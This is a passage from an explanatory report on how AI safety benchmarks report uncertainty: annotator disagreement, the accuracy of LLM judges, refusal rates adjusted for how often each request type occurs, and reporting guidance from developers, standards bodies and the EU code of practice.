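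The researchers make ten recommendations and turn them into a checklist. They want benchmarks to include:

- confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds for the main results
- agreement between annotators or judges
- changes in the score when the prompt's wording or the evaluator's version changes
- possible bias from who the annotators were and how they disagreed
- whose values define harm.

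Yu and colleagues argue that systematic disagreement between demographic groups is "signal, not noise", and that a majority vote can erase minority views. They cite a study by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Yet a benchmark with only a majority-vote rate, an interval and a kappa could satisfy the checklist, because the checklist doesn't include a rate curve or separate rates for each group.

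The researchers also propose adjusting benchmark results for how often people make each type of request:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 95.1% of a benchmark's requests for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up 0.14% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Multiplying that share by the 4.9% of requests that the model didn't refuse gives an adjusted frequency of about 0.007%. The same formula gives 0.90% for sexual content and 0.15% for violence and extremism. The paper's table lists 0.12% and 1.15% instead, which don't follow from its inputs. The adjustment helps show which failures users are likely to meet, but it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. People who disagree about what counts as sexual content would also disagree about how common requests for it are.

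To demonstrate their approach, Yu and colleagues estimated how well chatbots respond to teenagers in the United States. They report that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about non-suicidal self-injury get an inadequate response, or about 100,000 interactions a month. A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched an expert's on only 77% of the 30 items the researchers checked. Some of the mismatches may not affect whether a response counts as inadequate, but 4.2% is still far less certain than it looks. The researchers analyse evaluator error separately, but the 4.2% figure doesn't account for it.

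Some other benchmarks from 2026 report disagreement about their labels. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people judged each sampled item against a written safety rule, and on average 81.6% of their judgements matched the labels assigned by a language model. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, reports that three annotators all chose different labels for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher then chose the final labels. It also marks 36 questions that could belong to more than one category, so readers can check whether leaving them out changes the results.

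*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, gives confidence intervals for its annotators' kappa. For the models, it emphasises exact rates instead of error bars because the rates cover a whole fixed test set. Testing on the whole set removes the uncertainty from sampling items, but the rates could still change if different annotators had set the scoring standard.

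### What developers and official guidance say

Some developers publish part of this information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, gives average human safety scores with 95% intervals and shows how harmful responses are distributed by severity. A severity graph can separate mild harm from serious harm, but it may not distinguish a response that everyone finds mildly harmful from one that annotators disagree about.

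According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), reports that accompany new models often omit basic details of how developers tested them. The paper proposes a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would report how far human graders agreed, whether they compared an automated grader with people or other automated graders, and how uncertain the results are. They would also say which results would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they had registered those conditions in advance. Most of these items would be just as useful in a report on harmful exposure.

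Official guidance focuses on uncertainty from the choice of test items. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. This interval assumes the labels are correct, but ISED separately recommends disclosing how much people checked automated labels.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further on judges. It advises evaluators to check judges against people on a representative sample and to document their aggregation method. It also suggests using several judges and measuring their agreement. But its guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards.

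NIST, the US national standards institute, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on the draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST demonstrates a statistical model that divides the variation in benchmark scores into its sources and estimates how difficult each item is. Evaluators could use the same kind of model to estimate how much annotators vary, if they kept a code identifying each annotator.

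The European code has more force than this guidance because it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce for these models since August 2, 2026. Developers can also show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code mentions agreement between annotators only in its glossary, as an example of how a developer might avoid biased labels. The same entry also lists blinding, or hiding information that could influence the annotators, so a developer could follow the code without publishing how often annotators disagreed.
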